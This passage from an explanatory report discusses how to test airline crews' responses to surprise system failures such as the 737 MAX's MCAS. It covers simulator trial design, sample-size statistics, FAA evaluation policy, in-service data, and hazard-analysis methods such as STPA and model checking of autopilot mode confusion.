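Participants should receive the same training as future users. If they receive less, evaluators can't tell whether a mistake came from the design or from poor preparation. Extra practice with the failure will lead participants to expect it. GAMA warns that dwelling on one alert during training can also create that expectation, so instructors should cover it alongside many others.

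The organisers also need to give the pilots a believable reason for the session. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a 2005 experiment by H. Au in which 16 Boeing 737 pilots sat in front of a poster of a flight deck. The pilots thought they were helping to design a new alerting system, so they had no reason to review their emergency procedures beforehand. Although the setting was calm, they had trouble identifying failures and made errors in steps they were supposed to know by heart.

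Even with a good cover story, pilots can come to expect a failure if its timing is predictable. If each crew flies four one-hour flights and the failure always occurs on one of them, a crew that has had three uneventful flights can guess that the fourth will include it. Some crews should therefore complete all four without a failure, and small distractions, such as a change of runway, should occur throughout.

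### Alerts and pass criteria

The simulated failure has to look and sound as it would in service. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS left out the stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments, and omissions like these can remove the cues that would mislead a crew. According to Cardosi and colleagues, the pilots Au studied tended to fixate on the most prominent cue and run the checklist that matched it, even if it was the wrong one. Engineers can avoid such omissions by simulating the sensor failure itself and letting the aircraft's own software produce the effects.

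The pass criteria should depend on how long the crew has to correct the failure. Engineers can find the latest moment a correction would still work by simulating the failure without any pilot action. If that moment is 20 seconds into the failure, a crew that stops the trim at 12 seconds has 8 seconds to spare, and one that takes 21 seconds has failed.

Timing only the pilot's first action can make a failed recovery look successful. Chandra and colleagues cite a 1986 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots responded to ground-proximity warnings within about 5 seconds, but in many encounters raised the nose too slowly and too little to have survived. The criteria therefore have to cover the whole recovery, including height lost and highest speed reached.

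Organisers should also decide beforehand when they may discard a result. They can do so if the simulator breaks down, but not because a pilot performed poorly. In 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure. That result could easily have been dismissed as an outlier, even though only two pilots were tested.

### One surprise per pilot

After the first failure, a pilot knows that the session tests failures, so any later failure shows how an alert pilot responds. Giving 20 failures to one crew therefore cannot replace giving one failure to each of 20 crews. Repeated failures can also harm the participants. GAMA mentions fatigue, loss of confidence, and the risk that pilots will later use a response they practiced in the test in another aircraft where it would be wrong.

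Researchers can compare two designs by assigning each crew to one at random. They cannot assign pilots a level of experience, so to compare experienced and inexperienced pilots they have to recruit groups that are alike in other ways, such as aircraft type and recent practice.

These comparisons take many people. If 90% of crews in one group and 60% in the other would cope with the failure, a trial needs about 32 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Response times carry more information than a pass-or-fail result, so a trial that measures them can detect a large difference with fewer pilots, as Zheng's comparison did with eight in each group.

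Researchers can study several failures by varying which one each crew meets first. With 60 crews and four failures, each failure would be a true surprise to 15 crews. The later runs are still useful if researchers don't treat those failures as unexpected.

Finally, the organisers can warn the pilot of the original failure and repeat it, to distinguish a lack of flying skill from a failure to recognise the problem. The pilot will also have had practice by the second run, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of surprise.

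### How many crews are enough

If a proportion p of all crews would fail, the probability that n independent crews all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate were higher than this, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time. The last two columns of the table show the chance that a trial would miss a serious problem altogether.

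| Crews tested, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a perfect result if 10% of crews would fail | Chance of a perfect result if 20% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 33% |
| 8 | 31% | 43% | 17% |
| 21 | 13% | 11% | 1% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

Three successes in three trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 63%, though they don't show that such a rate is likely. Even if one crew in five would crash, a three-crew trial would have no crashes about half the time.

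If one of three crews fails, the upper bound rises to 86%. To keep the bound at 5% despite one failure, the trial would need 93 crews instead of 59.

The same formula applies to response times. If 59 randomly chosen crews take part, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all crews would respond within the slowest time recorded. With five crews, it can be 95% confident only that at least 55% would. If the manufacturer used the slowest of those five times as a realistic worst case, nearly half of future crews could respond more slowly.

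These calculations assume that the crews are independent and that the organisers picked them at random. Two pilots in one cockpit influence each other, so they count as one result. Crews from the same airline share training and habits, so each additional crew provides less information. Suppose a trial uses ten crews from each of six airlines, and the correlation between results within an airline is 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size of 60 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The trial then gives as much information as about 32 independent crews, and the upper bound after a perfect result is 9% instead of 5%.

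Testers can recruit fewer pilots by using a confederate, a pilot who knows the script and flies with each participant in turn. GAMA accepts this when a test is mainly about one pilot's response. But testers then cannot see how two surprised pilots would help or hinder each other, and good teamwork helped the faster of Boeing's two pilots in 2012.

Testing 59 crews for four hours each would take 236 simulator hours, or about 30 eight-hour days. The 5% bound would still be 500 times the one-in-10,000 failure rate required in the MCAS example.

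### What the FAA's evaluations can show

For certification tests of how crews use a flight deck, GAMA advises three to five crews, including the regulator's own, in line with European guidance. It recommends more than three for new, complex or highly integrated designs. Several national regulators have agreed on an approach to these tests through CATA, the group of certification authorities for large transport aircraft. Once the lead authority endorses the approach for a project, the others normally accept it, so a small trial in one country may support approval in several.

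The FAA also carries out operational evaluations, in which a Flight Standardization Board decides what type rating and minimum training pilots will need. The board uses "T tests" (unrelated to the statistical test) to compare a new or modified aircraft with an existing one. Cardosi and colleagues report that these tests usually involve two or three crews besides the FAA's pilots.

The number of passes is weak evidence with so few crews, so the board has to interpret how each crew performed. Experts can see that a crew recovered with only a second to spare, or succeeded because one pilot guessed correctly. They can also judge whether a mistake came from the aircraft or from one airline's procedures. These observations can reveal a weakness even when a crew passes, but they do not show how common it is.

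Cardosi and colleagues interviewed ten FAA staff, six of whom had chaired these boards, and found that the judgements lacked firm criteria. In one test, the board assesses how difficult manoeuvres are compared with those in the existing aircraft, but the guidance does not define difficulty. There was no written rule for when a crew that failed could try again, or when the board could discount a pilot as an outlier. Experts had decided these matters case by case without documenting their reasons. Under the rules, an aircraft must also not require exceptional piloting skill, but the researchers found no measurable definition of that term.

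The researchers want clearer criteria and a record of past decisions, but they oppose requiring the same number of flights for every evaluation, because a small change may need little testing and a complex one a great deal. One of the chairs also argued against rigid pass marks. Flexibility makes sense while a board is designing a test, but less sense after it has seen the results. A chair could choose criteria to suit each project and still write them down before the first crew flies.

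Timing also limits the boards. They often participate fully only in the last phases of certification, when there is pressure to get the aircraft into service and adding training is much easier than changing the design.

### The dispute over whom to include

Until recently, the FAA generally used its own pilots as subjects in these evaluations. The JATR panel found in 2019 that FAA pilots were not a representative sample of airline pilots.

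ACT ARC, an industry committee that advises the FAA on airline training, could not agree on a remedy. *Flight Standardization Board Test Subjects and Membership* (2021) sets out both positions. The Air Line Pilots Association, Airlines for America and the training company CAE wanted boards to strongly prefer line pilots and to justify in writing any decision not to use them. They argued that line pilots have recent experience of routine flying and ingrained habits, and that even a small modification can affect training more than expected.

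Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier, Dassault and Embraer wanted the manufacturer to propose, based on the risk, what experience the pilots should have. The board would consider line pilots when the FAA could not supply enough suitable people. Nobody had settled who would pay the line pilots.

The two sides did agree that manufacturers' own pilots should not be subjects in FAA evaluations, because they know too much about the aircraft. GAMA's 2025 method is less strict. It allows customer support and production pilots to take part in certification tests when airline pilots are unavailable, normally with the regulator's approval. The same objection applies to these pilots, even those who meet GAMA's definition of naïve, because someone who works for the manufacturer may know how its engineers think.

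#### Foreign airlines and varied experience

The 2020 certification act's requirement for airline pilots of varying experience also applies to foreign airlines. The FAA first implemented the requirement through a policy in December 2022. Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the policy drew on procedures from the 737 MAX's re-approval, in which line pilots took part alongside test pilots.

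The FAA's *Use of Air Carrier Pilots During Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2023) renewed the policy for airliners with 30 or more passenger seats and cargo aircraft derived from them. It sets no minimum number of airline pilots and does not define "varying levels of experience". The manufacturer identifies the airline pilots and the FAA accepts them, so a manufacturer could bias the evaluation by proposing unusually capable pilots. Drawing names at random from airline rosters would reduce this risk.

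Cardosi and colleagues interviewed FAA staff, who welcomed line pilots, but several had doubts about including pilots from foreign airlines. The FAA does not control those pilots' training, so a board may not know what performance to expect or how to interpret a failure. In some cultures, people are also more reluctant to criticise a design or admit to difficulty. Cardosi and colleagues add that a more varied group of pilots produces more varied results, so a trial needs more pilots to find a reliable pattern. They also advise against including pilots whose experience falls outside the range of the intended users.

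Including pilots from airlines outside the United States makes trial results more varied, but that is a reason to run larger trials. These pilots are among the intended users of most airliners, and both 737 MAX crashes happened to non-US airlines. Leaving these pilots out would reduce the variation without making the results more accurate.

Suppose 80% of an aircraft's future crews are experienced. If 2% of the experienced crews and 30% of the less experienced crews would mishandle a failure, then 7.6% of all crews would, and most of those would be less experienced. In a trial with three experienced crews, there would be a 94% chance that none of them mishandled the failure.

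Testing with a varied group of pilots can reveal language problems. Chandra and colleagues describe interviews with 30 airline pilots who spoke English as a second language. These pilots had trouble with abbreviations in system messages and with wordy manuals, and misunderstandings could delay their response to a malfunction. A manufacturer can fix the abbreviations and the manuals if it learns about the problems early enough.

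Testing a mix of pilots leaves fewer crews in each group, which makes each group's failure rate less certain. If 21 crews from three groups of seven all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13% for the whole sample but 35% for each group. GAMA's target of three to five crews is too small for the mix it recommends. For example, if the only crew with low hours is also the only one that speaks English as a second language, and it fails, testers cannot tell which of these mattered.

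When there is only enough money for a small trial, it may be better to recruit mainly from the group most likely to struggle, because if those crews cope, others probably will too. This group isn't always the least experienced. For a new control layout, it could be veterans of a different aircraft, whose habits may cause negative transfer.

### Why a simulator shows pilots at their best

Cardosi and colleagues advise treating performance in a simulator as a best case. Pilots there know that they are safe and being watched. They also expect something to happen, however good the cover story. On a real flight, the same failure might come at the end of a long night, while the crew is dealing with a delay and bad weather.

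Pilots' performance also depends on the form the failure takes. Casner's 747 pilots handled emergencies well when they looked like the ones in training but struggled with unfamiliar versions. Cardosi and colleagues also cite simulator research by Clewley and Nixon (2023), which found that unusual events led to more errors and slower responses than a random selection of safety events. A trial that uses a textbook version of a failure will therefore make crews look even better.

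If a crew fails in the simulator, the manufacturer should assume that crews will fail in service too. One exception is a simulator that lacks the motion, sounds or control forces that would alert a pilot in the real aircraft, which could make a crew slower than it would be in flight. If a crew succeeds, there should be some margin for worse conditions. How large that margin should be is still unknown, and finding out requires measurements from real flights.

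### Measuring crews in airline service

McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes an attempt to make such measurements at MITRE, which runs the FAA's research and development centre. The researchers searched five years of airline and FAA data, covering 30 million flights, for stalls and for cases where two aircraft came too close together. They found 16,000 relevant flight records, or about one for every 1,900 flights.

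Quick access recorders on these aircraft stored the alerts, button presses and control movements. The team used this data to time each step of the crew's response, such as lowering the nose, adding power and levelling the wings. They checked whether the crew had followed the procedure in the right order, and compared the crew's response time with the time available to prevent an accident. They then calculated how likely crews were to fail, either by running out of time or by making a mistake.

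None of these crews knew that a researcher would study their response, so their surprise was real. But stalls and traffic conflicts usually come with a distinct warning and call for a manoeuvre that pilots rehearse. The results may not apply well to failures like a faulty sensor, where the main difficulty is working out what is wrong. Recorders also show only when a pilot acted on a problem, not when the pilot first noticed it.

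MITRE hopes to adapt the tools that the US nuclear regulator uses to analyse human reliability. Its approach conflicts with the advice of Cardosi and colleagues, who consider it misguided to give pilots an error rate the way engineers give a component a failure rate. They argue that components of the same kind behave alike under the same conditions, whereas pilots differ in training, fatigue and much else. They also cite interviews in which no manufacturer wanted to use such probabilities in certification.

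A rate measured in airline service is good evidence about the crews, aircraft and alerts it came from, but much weaker evidence about a new aircraft with different alerts. For a new aircraft, airline data would be better used to check a simulator. Researchers could recreate a common event in the simulator, test crews without warning them, and measure how much faster they respond than crews did in service.

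#### How soon service data would help

At the limit for a "major" failure, a fleet of 1,000 airliners would have about 30 such failures a year. In two years, about 60 crews would face one unexpectedly. If all of them coped, the upper bound on the rate at which crews fail to cope would be 5%, as in the large simulator trial. Collecting the 30,000 events needed to support a rate of one in 10,000 would take 1,000 years.

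Service data is also available only once an aircraft is carrying passengers, so it cannot replace testing before approval. It can still reveal a wrong assumption before an accident if someone examines the first few events. When Cardosi and colleagues wrote their review, manufacturers did not have to supply data to support their assumptions about pilots, although FAA evaluators could ask for it.

#### What pilots' reports add

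Recorders log what a crew did, and pilots' own reports can help explain why. Chandra and colleagues searched a US database of voluntary safety reports from April 2021 to July 2022 and studied 20 events in which a malfunction affected, or could have affected, control of the aircraft. Crews had difficulty diagnosing the problem in about half of these events.

On one Boeing 737 flight, the captain's flight director bars kept disappearing without a warning message. The automatic thrust system then unexpectedly increased one engine's thrust. A low fuel pressure light came on although the tanks held 22,000 pounds of fuel, and a stabiliser trim light flickered without a change in pitch. The crew found no checklist that fitted and returned to the departure airport. Trial organisers could reproduce this confusing combination of faults, which they would be unlikely to invent themselves.

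Reports like these cannot show how often crews fail. Pilots choose whether to file them and write them from memory, usually without exact times. In an earlier study by Burian and Barshi, only 25 of 107 reports about abnormal events and emergencies described situations that the crew had handled well. Crews who deal with a fault smoothly may have less reason to report it, so the true proportion handled well could be much higher.

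Recorder data and pilots' reports would be more useful together. A recorder could show that a crew took 40 seconds to act, and the pilots could report that they spent 30 of those seconds on the wrong checklist. Cardosi and colleagues suggested mining such data, but warned that the cost might be prohibitive and that researchers would have to respect the agreements under which airlines provided it.

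## Pilot models, hazard analysis and checks of the automation's logic

Even a large trial covers only a few failures. Engineers can study many more on a computer or on paper, including failures too dangerous to test in flight. They can simulate thousands of flights with a mathematical model of a pilot, or search a design for ways the pilot and automation could together cause an accident. They can also check the automation's logic against what a pilot is likely to believe about it.

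### Simulating the pilot as well as the aircraft

The simplest pilot model is a fixed delay, such as the 35 seconds the NTSB allowed for the crew that ditched in the Hudson River. Cardosi and colleagues explain that investigators used this delay in simulations to find out whether the airliner could have glided to an airport. An aircraft without thrust keeps losing height, so the answer depends heavily on the length of the delay.

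A fuller model gives each simulated flight a different pilot. Suppose a failed sensor makes the automatic trim push the nose down. For each flight, the computer picks at random:

- how long the pilot takes to respond;
- what the pilot does first, such as using the trim switches, pulling on the column or starting the stall procedure;
- the gain and delay of the pilot's corrections, as in the crossover model.

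The simulation calculates the aircraft's motion and records whether the pilot recovers. A pilot who starts the wrong procedure after 3 seconds may do worse than one who uses the trim switches after 7 seconds. Another may act late and with high gain, stopping the dive but then making the aircraft oscillate.

An invented example with only the response time varying shows what such a simulation can and can't establish. Suppose the response times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a few are much longer than the rest. If m is the median response time, σ the spread and T the time available, then:

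share of crews too late = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m) / σ)

Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. With a median of 5 seconds, a spread of 0.6 and 10 seconds available, that value is 1.16, and about 12% of crews respond too late. If the median rises to 8 seconds, the value falls to 0.37, and about 36% respond too late.

The accident rate is the failure rate multiplied by this share. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example has 30 faults a year. With the shorter median, about four of them end in an accident; with the longer one, about 11 do. Adding three seconds to the median therefore nearly triples the accident rate.

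Engineers can also compare remedies. Training that cut the median from 5 seconds to 4 would halve the share of late crews, to 6%. A design change that doubled the available time to 20 seconds would cut that share to 1%.

The accident rate itself is much less certain, because it depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning the few slowest crews. The table keeps the 5-second median but adds a second possibility, in which 1% of crews misread the fault and never take the right action:

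| Time available | Too late, lognormal only | One accident per | Too late, if 1% never respond correctly | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 12.4% | 0.8 million hours | 13.3% | 0.75 million hours |
| 20 s | 1.0% | 10 million hours | 2.0% | 5 million hours |
| 47 s | 0.01% | 1 billion hours | 1.0% | 10 million hours |

With 47 seconds available, the first assumption just meets the limit for a catastrophic failure, and the second exceeds it by a factor of 100. Engineers could hardly distinguish the two in a trial of 60 crews with 10 seconds to act, because they would expect about seven crews to be late under the first assumption and eight under the second.

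Nine of the 16 pilots in Dehais and colleagues' "impossible descent" never responded correctly, so a smooth curve fitted to the other seven would have left out the most important result.

### One trim function, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) finds hazards without first estimating how often they occur. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it from a broader theory of how accidents happen. *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas, explains that the method covers component failures as well as unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. Thomas (2024) sets out four steps, which work as follows for an invented trim function much like the original MCAS.

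To **define the purpose** of the analysis, the analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, here the deaths of people on board. They then name the hazard that could lead to those deaths, which is an aircraft so far out of trim that the pilot cannot hold the nose up.

One step in the hazard analysis is to draw the control structure. The pilot commands the trim motor through switches on the control wheel and can cut the motor's power. The trim computer commands the same motor, using a measurement of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The pilot learns what the motor is doing from the turning trim wheel, the force on the column and the aircraft's pitch.

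**Identify unsafe control actions.** Thomas (2018) lists four ways in which a command, or its absence, can be unsafe. Analysts apply all four to the computer and to the pilot:

| How it is unsafe | Trim computer | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not lower the nose near a stall | Does not trim against an unwanted input |
| Given when it should not be | Trims nose-down when the wing's angle is normal | Cuts power to the motor while badly out of trim |
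| Too early or too late | Trims again before the pilot has finished correcting | Starts to correct when the column is already too heavy |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Keeps trimming after the angle has returned to normal | Releases the switch with the aircraft still out of trim |

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 reversed only part of the first MCAS input, then cut power to the electric stabilizer trim while the aircraft was still out of trim. Both actions are in the pilot's column, and an analyst could have listed them without knowing how likely they were.

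Analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. For a pilot's action, they ask which mistaken belief would make it seem sensible. Thomas (2020) gives the example of a pilot who raises the nose at low airspeed, believing that thrust is increasing or soon will increase.

With MCAS, one such belief was that moving the column against the electric trim would stop it. This was true of the previous model, the 737NG. *Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) describes a switch under the 737NG's cockpit floor that stops the trim in this way. On the MAX, MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the switch during nose-down MCAS inputs. Nothing in the cockpit showed which system was moving the trim, so a pilot could not predict whether pulling back would stop it.

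False MCAS activations came as separate inputs, each limited to 2.5° of stabiliser movement. Boeing expected pilots to recognise such an activation as a trim runaway, but Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, finds that this expectation relied on an undocumented assumption that the movement would always look continuous.

Analysts can turn each mistaken belief into a design requirement:

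| What the pilot may believe | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Pulling back will stop the trim | The column stops the trim whichever system is moving it |
| The trim has stopped, so the fault is over | The computer does not trim again after the pilot has corrected it, unless the angle has first returned to normal |
| The stall warning is genuine | The computer compares two sensors, and the display identifies a disagreement |
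| Cutting the power is enough | The procedure puts trimming before cutting the power, and the pilot can turn the manual wheel at any permitted speed |

The first requirement conflicts with the reason for disabling the floor switch. The designers would have to limit the trim's movement instead, as Boeing did in its revised software, so the pilot could always overcome it with the column.

### Fault trees and error probabilities

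A fault tree starts with a dangerous condition and branches down to the failures that could cause it. Engineers add the probabilities of two failures if either is enough to cause the condition, and multiply them if both are necessary and the failures are independent. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Fault trees work well for components with known failure rates. STPA doesn't calculate a probability, so it can't show that a design meets the one-in-a-billion limit.

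Problems arise when the causes are connected. Rose reproduces parts of two fault trees for the MAX. One covers autopilot malfunctions and includes input failures that wrongly engage MCAS without detection, with a probability below one in a billion. The other covers misleading airspeed and altitude and includes the failed angle sensor. An engineer looking at only one tree could easily miss that a single failed sensor might both cause the trim to move and produce the warnings that hid the cause.

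A fault tree is also poorly suited to events that repeat, such as trim inputs that the pilot only partly reverses each time. The order of these events matters, and they can repeat without any new failure.

Adding a human-error probability to the tree does not solve this. Suppose one pilot in 100 would miss the cause of the trim fault. The two pilots in a crew hear the same alarms and talk to each other, so their mistakes may not be independent. If they were independent, both pilots would miss the cause one time in 10,000, just low enough for the MCAS example. If the second pilot shares the first one's mistake half the time, both miss it one time in 200.

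Cardosi and colleagues report a similar concern from a review of certification practice by Mumaw, Billman and Feary. Safety assessments seem to assume that a system failure does not affect the pilot's performance, although stress makes that unlikely. Mumaw, Billman and Feary also found no required or recommended way to calculate an error probability for any pilot action.

#### Trials of STPA by regulators

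The FAA has sponsored a test of whether STPA finds more problems than standard methods do. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report that about 20 FAA specialists, with others from EASA, NASA, Brazil's regulator and the UN's aviation agency, learned the method and applied it to real systems that had already gone through a standard assessment. The participants then compared their results with problems that had emerged in service, which they had not known about until then. They had found real flaws that separate teams using existing methods had overlooked.

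Most participants also thought STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably, but this is weaker evidence because they already knew what had gone wrong. Many of the other findings are survey answers from people who had just taken the training, and Thomas helped write the method's handbook. The participants did not try STPA on a full certification project, and Thomas and Van Houdt say teams typically need an experienced facilitator.

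In 2025, engineers got a similar result when they analyzed a stall warning and protection system using both STPA and a functional hazard assessment with fault trees. With STPA they identified 31 unsafe control actions, including nine critical hazards that were missing from the other analysis.

### Searching for states where pilot and automation disagree

STPA relies on people to think of the dangerous sequences. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a model of a system has a given property. One form, model checking, can search every sequence the model allows. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu reviewed the use of formal verification on human-automation interaction and included the search for mode confusion among its applications.

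*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies model checking to an event from a NASA simulator study of airline crews. The crew of a simulated MD-88 airliner had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a capture mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the original setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, and this cancelled the capture mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

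Rushby described the autopilot with just two variables: its pitch mode, which could take four values, and whether altitude capture was armed. A third variable represented whether the pilot expected the aircraft to level off. The pilot's expectation followed a simple rule: once armed, the autopilot will level off unless the pilot disarms it. The program then tried the possible actions in every order, looking for a state in which the expectation was wrong. It found one in a quarter of a second:

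| Event | Autopilot | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing, capture not armed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climbing, capture armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture mode, no longer armed | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Climbing, capture not armed | **No** | **Yes** |

Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had analysed the same event by hand, proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached the target altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new disagreement. If the pilot temporarily held an intermediate altitude, the autopilot now disarmed the capture, but the pilot still expected it to work on the next climb.

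Rushby corrected that error, and the program found another. Pressing the arming button a second time during the capture made the pilot expect the climb to continue, but the aircraft still levelled off. The search finished without an error only after a further change. Each repair looked sensible by itself, which is a good reason to repeat the whole search after every change.

#### A forgetful pilot

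Rushby also let the simulated pilot forget, by allowing the pilot's expectation to flip at any moment, and the program then found many disagreements. They no longer affected the pilot's actions once Rushby added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before each action.

Boeing's research showed that real pilots miss many mode changes. On the MD-88, the only sign that capture was no longer armed was a display window that went blank. The result shows that the light gives enough information, but not that pilots would look at it.

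The pilot's beliefs in such a model should also be based on evidence, which analysts can take from training manuals or tests with real pilots. Cardosi and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Sarter and Woods tested pilots' understanding of a flight management system during a simulated flight. Fourteen pilots (70%) showed gaps in their understanding, for example when aborting a take-off at 40 knots with automatic thrust on.

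Another source is the aircraft that pilots flew before. Rushby suggested checking the beliefs of pilots trained on one aircraft against the logic of another. Barshi and colleagues later did much the same with the 737, comparing state diagrams of the trim systems in the NG and the MAX. The comparison showed that pulling on the column had a different effect in the MAX. They did this after the accidents, but both diagrams depend only on the design, so engineers could have drawn them beforehand.

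### Finding hazards without predicting their frequency

Cardosi and colleagues concluded that no valid method reliably predicts how pilots will behave in service. This is a serious objection to using simulated pilots to calculate an accident rate. In the invented example, a 1% assumption changed the answer by a factor of 100, and no affordable trial could check that assumption.

The objection is much weaker against STPA and model checking, because neither has to predict how often pilots will make a mistake. Engineers need only show that a competent pilot could plausibly hold a mistaken belief to justify testing it. The MD-88 search produced the exact sequence to try in a simulator, although it did not show how often a captain would adjust the climb rate just after the mode changed.

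Engineers can also use simulated pilots to choose tests. They can vary the speed, height and pilot's first response to find the situation that leaves the crew least time, then test real crews in it. For the trim function, they could recruit 737NG pilots, fail one angle-of-attack sensor without warning and see whether the pilots pull on the column and wait for that to stop the trim. A manufacturer that can afford only 60 crews would learn more from this test than from a failure chosen because it is easy to simulate. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to find automation surprises early in design.

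These methods can still miss hazards. A model checker covers every sequence in its model, but Rushby's model left out attention, workload and the time between events, and Rushby did not know whether it matched the real MD-88 autopilot. An STPA team may overlook a pilot belief that leads to a hazard. A list of hazards also can't establish whether a failure is "major" or "catastrophic" when the answer depends on how many crews would cope. If the design can't remove that dependence, the manufacturer still needs evidence from pilots.

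Regulators have been slow to say how such analyses should count. In 2023, GAMA noted that committees of SAE, an engineering standards body, were preparing reports on human considerations in safety assessment. Thomas and Van Houdt found that the FAA had no guidance for manufacturers who wanted to submit an STPA analysis. When the FAA reissued their report in May 2025, it changed only an administrative code. The specialists in their project also said that a manufacturer that finds new hazards with a new method has little reason to show them to the regulator, because doing so could lengthen certification.
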